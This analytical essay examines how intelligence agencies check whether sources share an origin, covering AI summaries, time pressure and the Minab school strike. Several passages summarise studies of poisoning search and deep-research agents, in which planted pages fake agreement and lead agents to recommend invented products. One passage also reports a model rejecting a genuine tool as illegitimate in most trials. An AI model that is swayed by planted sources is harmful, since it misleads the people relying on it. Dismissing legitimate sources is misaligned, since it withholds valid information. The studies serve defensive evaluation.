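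Some of SCSP's ideas have since entered the CIA's plans for AI "coworkers", which include comparing drafts with tradecraft standards. Hoodline's *CIA Taps AI Office Mates To Help Spies Sift Secrets Faster* (2026) reports that the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, and that Ellis said the tools would not "do the thinking for our analysts". It is unclear whether managers will review drafts less as a result.

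The CIA also has a platform called OSIRIS, which summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to a June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief. A check for shared origins would be especially useful there because the system handles a lot of press reporting and could warn analysts about copied reports before they start to write.

### Outside assurance of the tool

Several officials in the British exercise wanted a formal scheme to approve AI models. Hughes and colleagues found that the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for its AI systems, and proposed two levels of checking. A central programme would check that a tool met basic requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its developers had recorded its biases. Each agency would then decide whether the tool suited a specific problem, using a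 process that was itself accredited.

This is the only design in which someone outside the agency confirms that the agency's checks work. The inspectors would come from technical bodies in the intelligence community and elsewhere in government. They would know the work and could see secret material, but they might hesitate to reject a tool that their colleagues had built.

A tool can also pass an evaluation and later become unreliable. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data came to differ from the training data. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris had earlier urged agencies to keep evaluating systems after deployment because the world around them changes (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, 2021). For example, a media group might buy ten regional newspapers and fill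 them with state agency stories. A tool would summarise those papers as accurately as before, but its count of outlets would become a misleading measure of source diversity.

Hughes and colleagues accept the need for continuous monitoring, so their programme could include repeat tests. Its minimum requirements do not mention articles that share an origin, but an inspector could add a simple test for them. The inspector would give the tool fourteen articles, thirteen of them reworded from one news agency story, and check whether its summary gave the number of origins as two or fourteen. If the tool failed, an intelligence agency could still use it for translation but warn analysts not to rely on its counts.

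The British government gave a noncommittal response, promising to "carefully consider the findings", as quoted by DIGIT, a technology news site. Two years later, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that a range of factors still limited both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them. The study concerns a market, so the agencies may have built their own assurance services, but they would have few outside suppliers to draw on.

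### Faster adoption and looser rules

Every added check takes time, and some authors think agencies already move too slowly. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, urged intelligence agencies in 2021 to adopt AI throughout their work. The president has since ordered faster adoption in NSPM-11.

Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, similarly argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* (*Studies in Intelligence*, September 2026) that generative AI has increased the pressure for "radical change" in how agencies meet their customers' demands. He describes six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence and proposes investments and policy changes to bring them about. He warns that without change, the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it.

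Schlickenmaier had raised his concern about competition earlier, in *Agile Analysis* (2023), where he pointed out that companies selling satellite imagery had led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022. Companies could also collect signals from space by then. He wanted agencies to borrow methods from start-ups, which release an early version of a product and improve it as customers respond. This approach suits a dashboard better than a warning of attack, because an official may act on the first version of a warning before anyone corrects it.

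Because of the same competition, The Cipher Brief's May 2026 article puts more weight on method. It argues that private suppliers have different incentives and tolerate different risks, so rigorous tradecraft is what sets the agencies apart. It acknowledges that rigour can conflict with speed and expects analysts and managers to handle the trade-off, but does not say which checks they may skip when time runs out.

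These positions are compatible if the rules that change are the ones for buying and approving software. SCSP found that managers had banned generative AI or severely limited its use because of unclear legal and policy guidance and doubts about the technology. Clearer permission would speed adoption without removing any check on sources. Better tools can also shorten the checks, as grouping the fuel articles by news agency would.

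## Methods and experiments for finding sources that share an origin

A duty to establish that two sources have separate origins may be impossible to fulfil if taken literally. An analyst can show that two reports share an origin by finding one link between them, but showing that they are independent means ruling out every link, including any that left no record. A more realistic duty would be to trace each report as far back as the records allow and note where the trail ended.

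### Tracing reports by hand

To trace a report, the analyst looks for whoever supplied the claim, such as a news agency credited at the top of an article or a colleague whom an informant mentions. The analyst repeats this for each source until reaching someone who observed the event or a document that credits nobody. The fourteen articles in the fuel example require fourteen traces, which is less work than comparing all 91 possible pairs.

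Software can follow the same steps if a database stores what each item came from. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a record with no parent is its own root, and every other record inherits the roots of its parents. Five summaries of one article therefore share one root. The scheme has two acknowledged weaknesses: a missing parent link hides a dependence, as when an informant leaves out who told them, and separate roots can still be correlated, as with the three dockers who could see only one quay.

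Medical researchers already do this kind of tracing. One clinical trial often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, calls for reviewers to link all the reports of one study. Reviewers can often do so by matching trial registration numbers. News articles have no equivalent, but intelligence agencies could give every report from one informant a common number, which would have helped analysts outside the CIA before the Iraq war.

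Without such numbers, people have to judge from the text. In the news-copying study by Metales and colleagues, two of the researchers separately labelled 100 pairs of articles and agreed every time on whether the pair had a common source. This was easy because most of the pairs were near-identical. They then labelled 250 pairs that seemed to cover the same event in different words. For 47 of these (19%), they either disagreed or both found the relationship unclear. They were not intelligence analysts, but they had the full text of both articles and no deadline, so an analyst with only summaries would probably do worse.

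### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Database researchers faced a similar problem when they merged conflicting records from many websites. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava showed how to detect copying from the data alone, mainly by looking for shared errors. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one.

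Suppose each source is wrong on 20% of items, and each item has ten equally likely wrong values. Two independent sources are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each source gives any particular wrong value 2% of the time, so both give that value with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. There are ten wrong values, so the probability that both sources make the same error is 0.004.

Now suppose one source copies the other on 80% of items and researches the rest itself. The chance that both make the same error is 0.8 × 0.2 for copied items plus 0.2 × 0.004 for the rest, or 0.1608. The chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.768.

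| Result on one item | Independent sources | One copies the other | Copying relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 times as likely |
| Same error | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 times as likely |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 times as likely |

If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that one source copies the other, a single shared error raises that estimate to 91%. A shared correct answer raises it only to 23%, and a disagreement lowers it to about 5%.

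Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 book listings from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Taking the most common list of authors gave the right answer for 71 books. Discounting suspected copies raised this to 83. Also allowing for each store's accuracy and for near-matching names raised it to 89. The full version took just over three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, so a lack of computing power would not stop an agency from using it.

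### Where copy detection fails

An analyst usually doesn't know which answers are wrong, so Dong and colleagues' program starts by estimating the true values. It uses those estimates to work out which sources probably copied others, gives the copies less weight and then estimates the true values again. In a small example with five databases, two had copied a third, and a majority vote gave the wrong employer for three of five researchers. The program got all five right once it accounted for copying and the sources' accuracy. But in one simulation where independent sources were wrong 90% of the time, the program could still select the copied errors even though it had detected the copying.

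The method also needs sources that cover many of the same items. The researchers looked for copying only between bookstores with at least ten books in common, whereas an informant and a newspaper may have only the port closure in common. Whether the port closed is also a yes-or-no question, so it has only one wrong answer. With the same error and copying rates, a shared error on such a question is only about four times as likely if one source copied the other as it is if they worked independently. Analysts can learn more from mistakes in incidental details, such as a misspelt ship's name or the wrong berth number, because two people are unlikely to make the same one independently.

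*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that when a source copies from an accurate one, there are few shared errors to reveal the copying. Differences in a source's own accuracy may then help. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source is more likely to be a partial copier if its accuracy on the items it shares with another source differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest. For example, a local paper that is accurate only on foreign news may be copying that news from an agency.

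Programs that match text miss paraphrased copies. Metales and colleagues instead measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article were missing from an earlier one, and flagged the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% were new. This test caught between 81% and 91% of the articles that three language models had reworded, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent pairs. It caught only 11 of 63 pairs (17%) that human journalists had written from a common source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. When a model was told to invent extra details, the test caught 74%.

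A deceiver can exploit the same weakness by giving each false witness a different background story. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of liars trying to establish one false value against 25 ordinary sources, 20 of which were copiers. Even 1,000 liars failed if they copied one another on everything, but six succeeded if they copied only half of their other answers. Four were enough if the liar whom the others copied was otherwise always right and they copied 80% of that liar's answers. An intelligence service does much the same thing when it feeds true but minor information through several agents before a deception. Comparing the finished reports is unlikely to expose this, so the analyst would need the collectors' files on how each agent came forward.

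### How accurately AI tools cite

AI research tools could do some of the tracing if their citations were reliable. Many are "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a report with references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 doctoral-level tasks in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with web search. On another benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from real users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

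*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public tools, found a wider spread, with the share of unsupported statements ranging from 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5% for the worst tool. Between 55% and 95% of answers to debate questions were one-sided. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to today's best tools, but the variation between tools shows that an agency should test the one it plans to use.

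Tools may also be more likely to omit sources when readers most need them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 (9%) cited nothing. Summaries were more likely to lack sources when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

Even perfect citations would not reveal that sources share an origin. Two AI reports may also rely on the same material. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that, for many common topics, agents' reports consistently drew on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. If an analyst asks two tools the same question and gets the same answer, both answers may come from the same forum thread.

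### Repeated claims and disclosed origins

Several experiments have tested whether language models give too much weight to repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 documents. Repeating one document in different words changed the models' answers more, on average, than adding distinct evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference for more credible ones. They developed a method that cut this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

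Changes in wording can mislead stronger models too. In an experiment by Metales and colleagues with claims about invented people, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three identical reports and 100% after three differently worded ones. Acceptance fell to 36% when a note said the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story. With identical reports, a similar note stopped the model from accepting true claims as well as false ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note. The model seems to have taken the note as a warning against the claim rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

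Removing the copies before the model sees them worked better. In a simulated news stream, showing four models only one report from each group of detected copies reduced their acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points. Their acceptance of true claims fell by at most about four points.

However, telling a good model to count each source once can make it worse. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how correlated the errors within each source were. When those errors were uncorrelated, three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports. They were worth 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.6, while three exact copies were worth one.

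When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without an instruction to count each source once. When given that instruction, they followed it in all 744 cases, and their answers typically moved 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were unrelated, but better when the reports were copies. An agency that builds such a rule into its tools could therefore discard what an informant learned on separate visits. It would be safer to record how the reports are related and let a capable model weigh them.

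That still depends on the model using what it knows. Krishna and colleagues tested this with medical papers. One claim was that a drug reduces migraines, and the first evidence for it came from a trial called STRIVE. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of two other papers came from a different trial, it chose correctly in all ten attempts. But in separate sessions, when they showed it a later STRIVE paper and asked it to assess the evidence as a whole, it marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with two other claims.

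In two further cases, the error had occurred in four of five attempts, and adding trial labels and an instruction to group papers by trial removed it. The set of claims is small, and repeated attempts at the same claim add little evidence. But the result suggests that an agency should test a tool by having it write an assessment, because a tool that correctly identifies reports with a shared origin when asked may still count them twice in a draft.

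Models also differ in how much a stated origin affects their choices. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) presents a benchmark in which two speakers give the same account, and only whether they relied on one shared observation or on separate ones varies. This change shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In a different arrangement of the evidence, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than one point. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the shifts measure sensitivity to origins, not accuracy.

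### Planted pages that appear to agree

In those experiments, the model received either the reports' origins or material from which it could infer them. Someone who plants false information will try to hide that the reports share an origin. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* that in March 2026 a television investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews of it online, and several chatbots then recommended it.

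Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the top search results with planted pages that promoted a chosen product or service. In one version, three pages of different kinds, such as a news article and a forum post, agreed without mentioning one another. On average, the models recommended the promoted product or service in 25% of these cases. In another version, a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both. The average rose to 37%, even though the chain of citations was visible.

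Across all types of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31% of the time. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the apparent variety of sources mattered most. Attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two different-looking pages and 77% with three, while repeating the same page made little difference. Source diversity is therefore easy to fake when an analyst judges it by the type of outlet.

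Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes flagged planted results as possibly coordinated, as an analyst would want. But in a separate test without planted pages, it rejected a genuine software tool as not legitimate in eight of ten cases. An intelligence tool that rejected sources this readily could dismiss a true warning from several unfamiliar sources.

Bi and colleagues studied whether agents check a brand before recommending it. They added 770 planted pages about invented brands to about 72,000 real ones, and gave ten agents 120 shopping questions. They counted a check only if the agent searched for evidence about the specific brand and then opened a new page from outside the planted set. Agents that had seen planted pages did this in about 2% of runs. A prompt warning them about manipulation raised the figure to 17%.

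The table gives the share of runs in which agents that had seen the planted pages recommended an invented brand. In this version, the pages included fake ratings, certificates and test reports.

| Agent | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65% | 47% |

With the warning, agents checked as often when the planted pages had fake supporting evidence as when the pages made bare assertions. Yet they recommended the invented brand in 39% of runs with the fake evidence, compared with 29% without it. An agency that only counted how many checks its tools performed would miss this difference.

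*The Synthetic Web* (2026) uses a benchmark with the opposite design. In its artificial internet, several independent articles usually support a true claim, while a planted falsehood typically appears in only one. An agent could score well on this benchmark by counting the articles that support each claim, but the same method would mislead it in the tests with several planted pages. Agencies choosing a tool should therefore consider how a test was built as well as the tool's score.

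All these tests used open web pages, and most of the planted pages promoted products. A foreign intelligence service would have more money and patience than a marketer, but an agency's analysts also have intercepts and satellite images, which a marketer cannot plant.

### Whether readers open the sources

Members of the public rarely follow citations, although most of the rules on sourcing assume that someone will. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States and found that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research study that reported the same 1% figure and also found that people clicked ordinary search results about half as often when a summary appeared. The two 1% figures probably come from the same panel, so they should count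 as one finding.

People check chatbot references somewhat more often, but they still leave most of them unchecked. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates for any system tested. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

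In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), however, the 30 participants did not click significantly fewer results when they had an AI summary, and they seldom expanded the summary beyond its first four lines. People looking for papers need the papers themselves, which a summary cannot replace. With only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

None of these people were intelligence analysts, who have training, a professional duty to cite sources and managers who may question them, so analysts may check much more often. Clicks also don't show whether a reader noticed that the sources were one-sided. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of this with analysts. In a simple test, they could give two groups of analysts the fuel summary with working links, but group the articles by news agency for only one group. They could then count how many analysts in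 each group opened the radio station's report and how many wrote that the province had run out of fuel.

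## Source review under time pressure

An analyst who has to report within the hour cannot trace forty reports to their origins. In such cases, ICD 206 lets agencies omit some sourcing or supply it after publication.

### Publishing first and citing later

Under Section D.7 of ICD 206, an agency can ask ODNI in writing to exempt a type of product from specific provisions if it foresees "mission critical circumstances" that will consistently prevent that type from complying. The agency must explain why those provisions are infeasible. Hourly bulletins during missile attacks might qualify.

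Section D.8 covers single products for which an agency cannot supply full sourcing before release, for example in a crisis or a "time-sensitive or unit-level" military operation. The agency does not have to apply to use it, and nobody outside the agency has to agree that the matter was urgent. ODNI requires the agency to reissue the product with its sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. The agency can delay only the sourcing, so ICD 203's standards on assumptions and alternatives still apply on the day of release, in a form that suits the product's timeline.

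Adding sources after a paper is issued protects the record, because the agency must keep the reissued version. A colleague who returns to the subject in May can then see which reports a March judgment relied on. Such a record would have helped in drafting the 2002 Iraq estimate, which reused text from earlier papers to save time.

Source review cannot protect a decision if it happens after an official has already made it. Suppose an agency reports on 3 March that a port has closed, and the navy diverts two supply ships that afternoon. On 2 April, after the ships have unloaded elsewhere, the agency reissues the report with endnotes, and a careful reader notices that all three sources repeat one ministry announcement.

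D.8 also requires the analyst to add sources, but does not require them to reconsider the judgment. An analyst who writes endnotes four weeks later has a published conclusion to defend and may look mainly for reports that support it. An article in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and adding citations late could easily turn into that.

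### Recalling a bad product

If the analyst discovers a serious error, a separate policy applies. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) replaced a 2005 memorandum. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* still lists it, though ODNI is reviewing all such policies.

Agencies must give each notice one of five labels. An administrative revision corrects an error such as a misspelling, while a substantive revision changes the content without invalidating the product. An administrative recall withdraws a product for a technical, legal or policy reason, such as the wrong classification. A substantive recall withdraws it because of serious doubts about the information, the source or the judgment. The fifth label is for recalls under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Agencies may no longer title a notice "fabrication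 notice", which is what Defense HUMINT called its 2002 warning about the Iraqi defector.

The memorandum addresses most of what went wrong with that warning. Agencies must send a notice to everyone who received the original product, giving the reason and naming someone who can explain it. They should link the notice electronically to the original "whenever possible". They must also be able to quickly find their own products that rely on a recalled one, and must promptly tell the readers of those products. Because agencies must already explain recalls, Curlee's proposal that Congress require a written rationale would mainly add the intelligence committees to those who receive the explanation.

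Adding endnotes after publication makes recalls harder to carry out, so the products that analysts had least time to check are also the hardest to trace when a source is recalled. Suppose an agency publishes a crisis assessment without endnotes on 1 March, and another agency recalls the main report it relied on on 10 March. Software that searches endnotes for the recalled report's number will not find the assessment until the sourced version comes out, perhaps on 31 March. Until then, someone has to remember that the assessment used the report.

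AI summaries can cause the same problem. If a system summarised the report in February and an analyst saved only the summary, the analyst has the claim without the report's number. ICD 505's traceability provision would help if the system had kept the link to the report.

### Forty reports and 48 minutes

Suppose an analyst has an hour before a briefing to check an AI system's summary of 40 reports about a foreign army. The analyst needs six minutes to open each report, find the relevant passage and compare it with the summary, so checking all 40 would take four hours. The summary cites eight reports for its main judgment, that a brigade has left its barracks, and the analyst can check those in 48 minutes.

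This is sensible because it should catch a misread or invented claim where one would do the most harm. But suppose all eight reports trace back to a statement by one exile group. Four newspapers printed it, two embassies passed on the newspaper reports, and two informants heard it from a member of the group. All eight would still pass, because each does report that the brigade has left.

By the earlier calculation, eight independent reports would raise the probability from 20% to above 99.9%, while eight that share one origin would raise it only to 43%. The check may even make the error more persuasive, because the analyst can truthfully write that a person has read every report behind the judgment.

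The AI system also chose the eight reports. If one of the other 32 describes the brigade as still in its barracks, the analyst won't learn this unless the summary mentions it.

More time or staff might not solve this. Five analysts could check all 40 reports in 48 minutes by taking eight each, but they would miss the shared origin unless they recorded where each report came from and compared notes, and a single analyst could do better by spending the same time differently.

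| Use of the time | Minutes | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 40 reports with the summary | 240 | Errors in the summary, reports that disagree | A shared origin |
| Compare the eight cited reports with the summary | 48 | Errors in the most important passages | A shared origin, disagreement among the other 32 |
| Look for the origins of the eight (two minutes each), compare one in full, then read four of the other 32 at random | 46 | A shared origin that the reports record, some disagreement | Errors in the other seven passages, most of the 32 |

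Reading four of the 32 reports at random is a weak safeguard. If eight of the reports disagree with the judgment, the sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one. If only two disagree, the chance is about 24%. Asking the system to list every report that disagrees might find more, but the analyst would then be relying on the tool that had left them out.

In two minutes, an analyst can find a report's origin if it is stated, but can't investigate one that is missing. The analyst can still write a note in less than a minute telling the official what remains unknown: "We have read 12 of the 40 reports. The eight behind this judgment may all come from one exile group." D.8 lets the agency postpone this note, but the note is useful only if the official reads it before deciding.

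### How people use AI advice in a hurry

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task and were also shown an AI system's estimates. In both sessions, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

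| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error, and the professionals relied on it more when they had to hurry. The countdown did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth. This last finding is based on only 38 cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

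A "correct judgment" here meant an estimate on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a DNA test. The AI led people to cross that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. A tool can therefore improve average accuracy and still lead to worse judgments on the question that determines the next step. Participants also felt more confident with the AI, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. More experienced professionals relied on it less.

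The task differed greatly from intelligence analysis. Participants could not open a source to check the AI's estimate, so the experiment measured how much weight they gave to advice, not whether they looked for evidence. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because they are being timed.

Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect "robust" and cites seven studies. It uses the effect to test a new measure of reliance, comparing 20 people who had one hour to build a web application with 20 who had four hours. But Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings as mixed, and cite one experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. One of the seven studies is by Rosbach's group, so the two papers are not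 entirely independent evidence.

Taking more time also has a drawback. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer rejected more of the wrong AI advice but also more of the right advice. Those with more at stake deferred to wrong advice more often, although this was only a trend. If it holds for analysts, the importance of a crisis would not by itself make them more careful.

One possible remedy is to have analysts write down a provisional view before they see the AI's answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns emergency medicine, cites studies in which this step made people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The step may therefore be more useful with a tool that is often wrong than with one that is usually right.

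### Edmondson's warning and the push for speed

Experiments that last a few minutes cannot detect a gradual change in how analysts think. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, warns of such a change in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. The essay argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which over time makes it harder for analysts to sustain deeper understanding and "epistemic restraint", the discipline to hold back from a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Nobody intends this result, and it seldom causes an immediate error.

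Edmondson wants tradecraft to account for these "selection effects" and analysts to make their "posture choice" explicit. In the example of the 40 reports, an analyst might state at the start whether the product is a quick summary or a tested judgment. A commander could then decide how much to risk on it.

The argument is plausible but difficult to test. If the damage rarely appears as an immediate error, an agency with no recent failures cannot conclude that it is safe. It could instead look for signs of damage, such as whether it expresses less doubt in its products than it did five years ago on questions of similar difficulty.

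*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), from the National Intelligence University, offers some support. It calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that the intelligence agencies have adopted, and stresses that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate. Schlickenmaier worries more that the agencies will change too slowly.

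A similar dispute concerns military units in the field, where some people argue that operations move too fast for analytic standards. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* rejects this view because people without time for analysis fall back on intuition, and the standards exist largely to correct the biases of intuition.

In a speech on 30 June 2026, weeks after NSPM-11 had ordered faster adoption, CIA director John Ratcliffe sided firmly with speed, criticising a culture that "too often emphasized process over speed". He said the agency used to take up to 24 months to buy a technology and at least nine more to assess its security. It now aimed to complete most purchases within six months, had made nearly 400 in half a year, and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*).

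The process Ratcliffe described was mostly about buying technology, and an agency that buys faster might also get better checking tools sooner. His approach suits software better than finished assessments, because an agency can replace a tool that works poorly, but an official may act on a flawed assessment before the agency corrects it. Ratcliffe also insisted that good intelligence would always require good human judgment.

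Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, presented its AI "coworkers" as assistants to analysts, but he expects the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade (Defense One, 2026). Other agencies are moving the same way. The National Security Agency planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a new AI centre, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). Revised Pentagon principles envisage AI, instead of people, starting some actions in selecting targets while people monitor it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

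### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at least one US missile struck a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Many of the dead were children. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

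The Pentagon investigated the school strike in Iran but had not published its findings by late October. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The account below therefore depends largely on unnamed officials.

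According to Pentagon investigators, military intelligence had identified the site of the Iranian primary school as a military facility years earlier and did not update the entry. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details appear in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an American report. The Decoder gives a similar account and credits the *Los Angeles Times*. The two articles probably have the same origin, so they should count as one source.

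Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it had already identified. By September, according to 凤凰网, investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and old images. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. EconoTimes cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

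These accounts can both be true, since people may have created the outdated entry and left it in place, and others may then have assumed software would catch it. Rosbach and colleagues use the term "omission error" for a mistake that people overlook because an automated system fails to flag it, and Minab is an example if the September account is right.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. EconoTimes reported that retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. A human decision would not show that anyone had checked the entry, because a person can approve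 a target without looking at a recent image.

This kind of error can also happen without AI. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, then CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 342 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If comparing each target with a recent image took six minutes, a day's targets would take about 34 hours, or five people on eight-hour shifts. This estimate is rough because the first day was busier and some targets need much longer. But fixed sites can be checked before a war begins, and in this case the analyst's note had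 existed for seven years. Connecting the two systems beforehand would have taken no time on the day of the strike.

### Whether ICD 206 covers target lists

The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school a target and passed the information to Central Command, according to Gizmodo's summary of the *New York Times* report. ICD 206 applies to the agency in general because it belongs to the intelligence community, but it is less clear whether the directive applied to this information.

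The directive's glossary supports the view that the directive applies. It counts a "database" or "compilation" as an analytic product if an agency's analysts create it, the agency reviews it and outsiders receive it. Central Command would count as an outsider because it is not part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the label "naval building" is an assessment of what an image shows. D.8's reference to "unit-level military operations" also suggests that ODNI expected the directive to cover some products that commanders use in combat.

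However, a product must also belong to a type on ODNI's list, and an agency could reasonably regard a target database as reference data and leave it off. Target lists compiled by Central Command's staff would probably fall outside the directive, since the command is not an intelligence agency. Recommendations that software generates without an agency's analysts would probably fall outside it too. ICD 206 probably did not govern the final target list, though it may have governed some of the assessments behind it.

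Coverage under ICD 206 could have helped in one respect, because the directive calls for a source descriptor when a source's information is much older than its publication date. A target entry reissued in 2026 from a decade-old image would then have carried a warning about the image's age. But under D.8 the agency could have supplied that warning up to 30 days after the strike.

The directive would not have brought the 2019 note to anyone's attention, because analysts cite only the sources they used, and nobody preparing the strike seems to have seen it. A substantive recall of the original assessment would have been more effective, since a recall notice must go to everyone who received the product, but the published accounts mention only a note.

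### Spending the saved time on checking

Supporters of AI can reply that it frees time for checking. The Cipher Brief argues that faster information makes validation and expert judgment more valuable, and an analyst who no longer has to read every report could spend the time saved on both.

How much time AI saves depends on the kind of check. Suppose an analyst without AI would need four hours to read the 40 reports and one hour to summarise them. If the AI does this in a minute and the analyst then compares all 40 reports with the summary, the saving is only about an hour, because most of the time AI saves comes from people not reading the reports. The selective check in the table takes 46 minutes and leaves more than four hours free, so the analyst could trace the exile group's statement in much more depth and still finish early.

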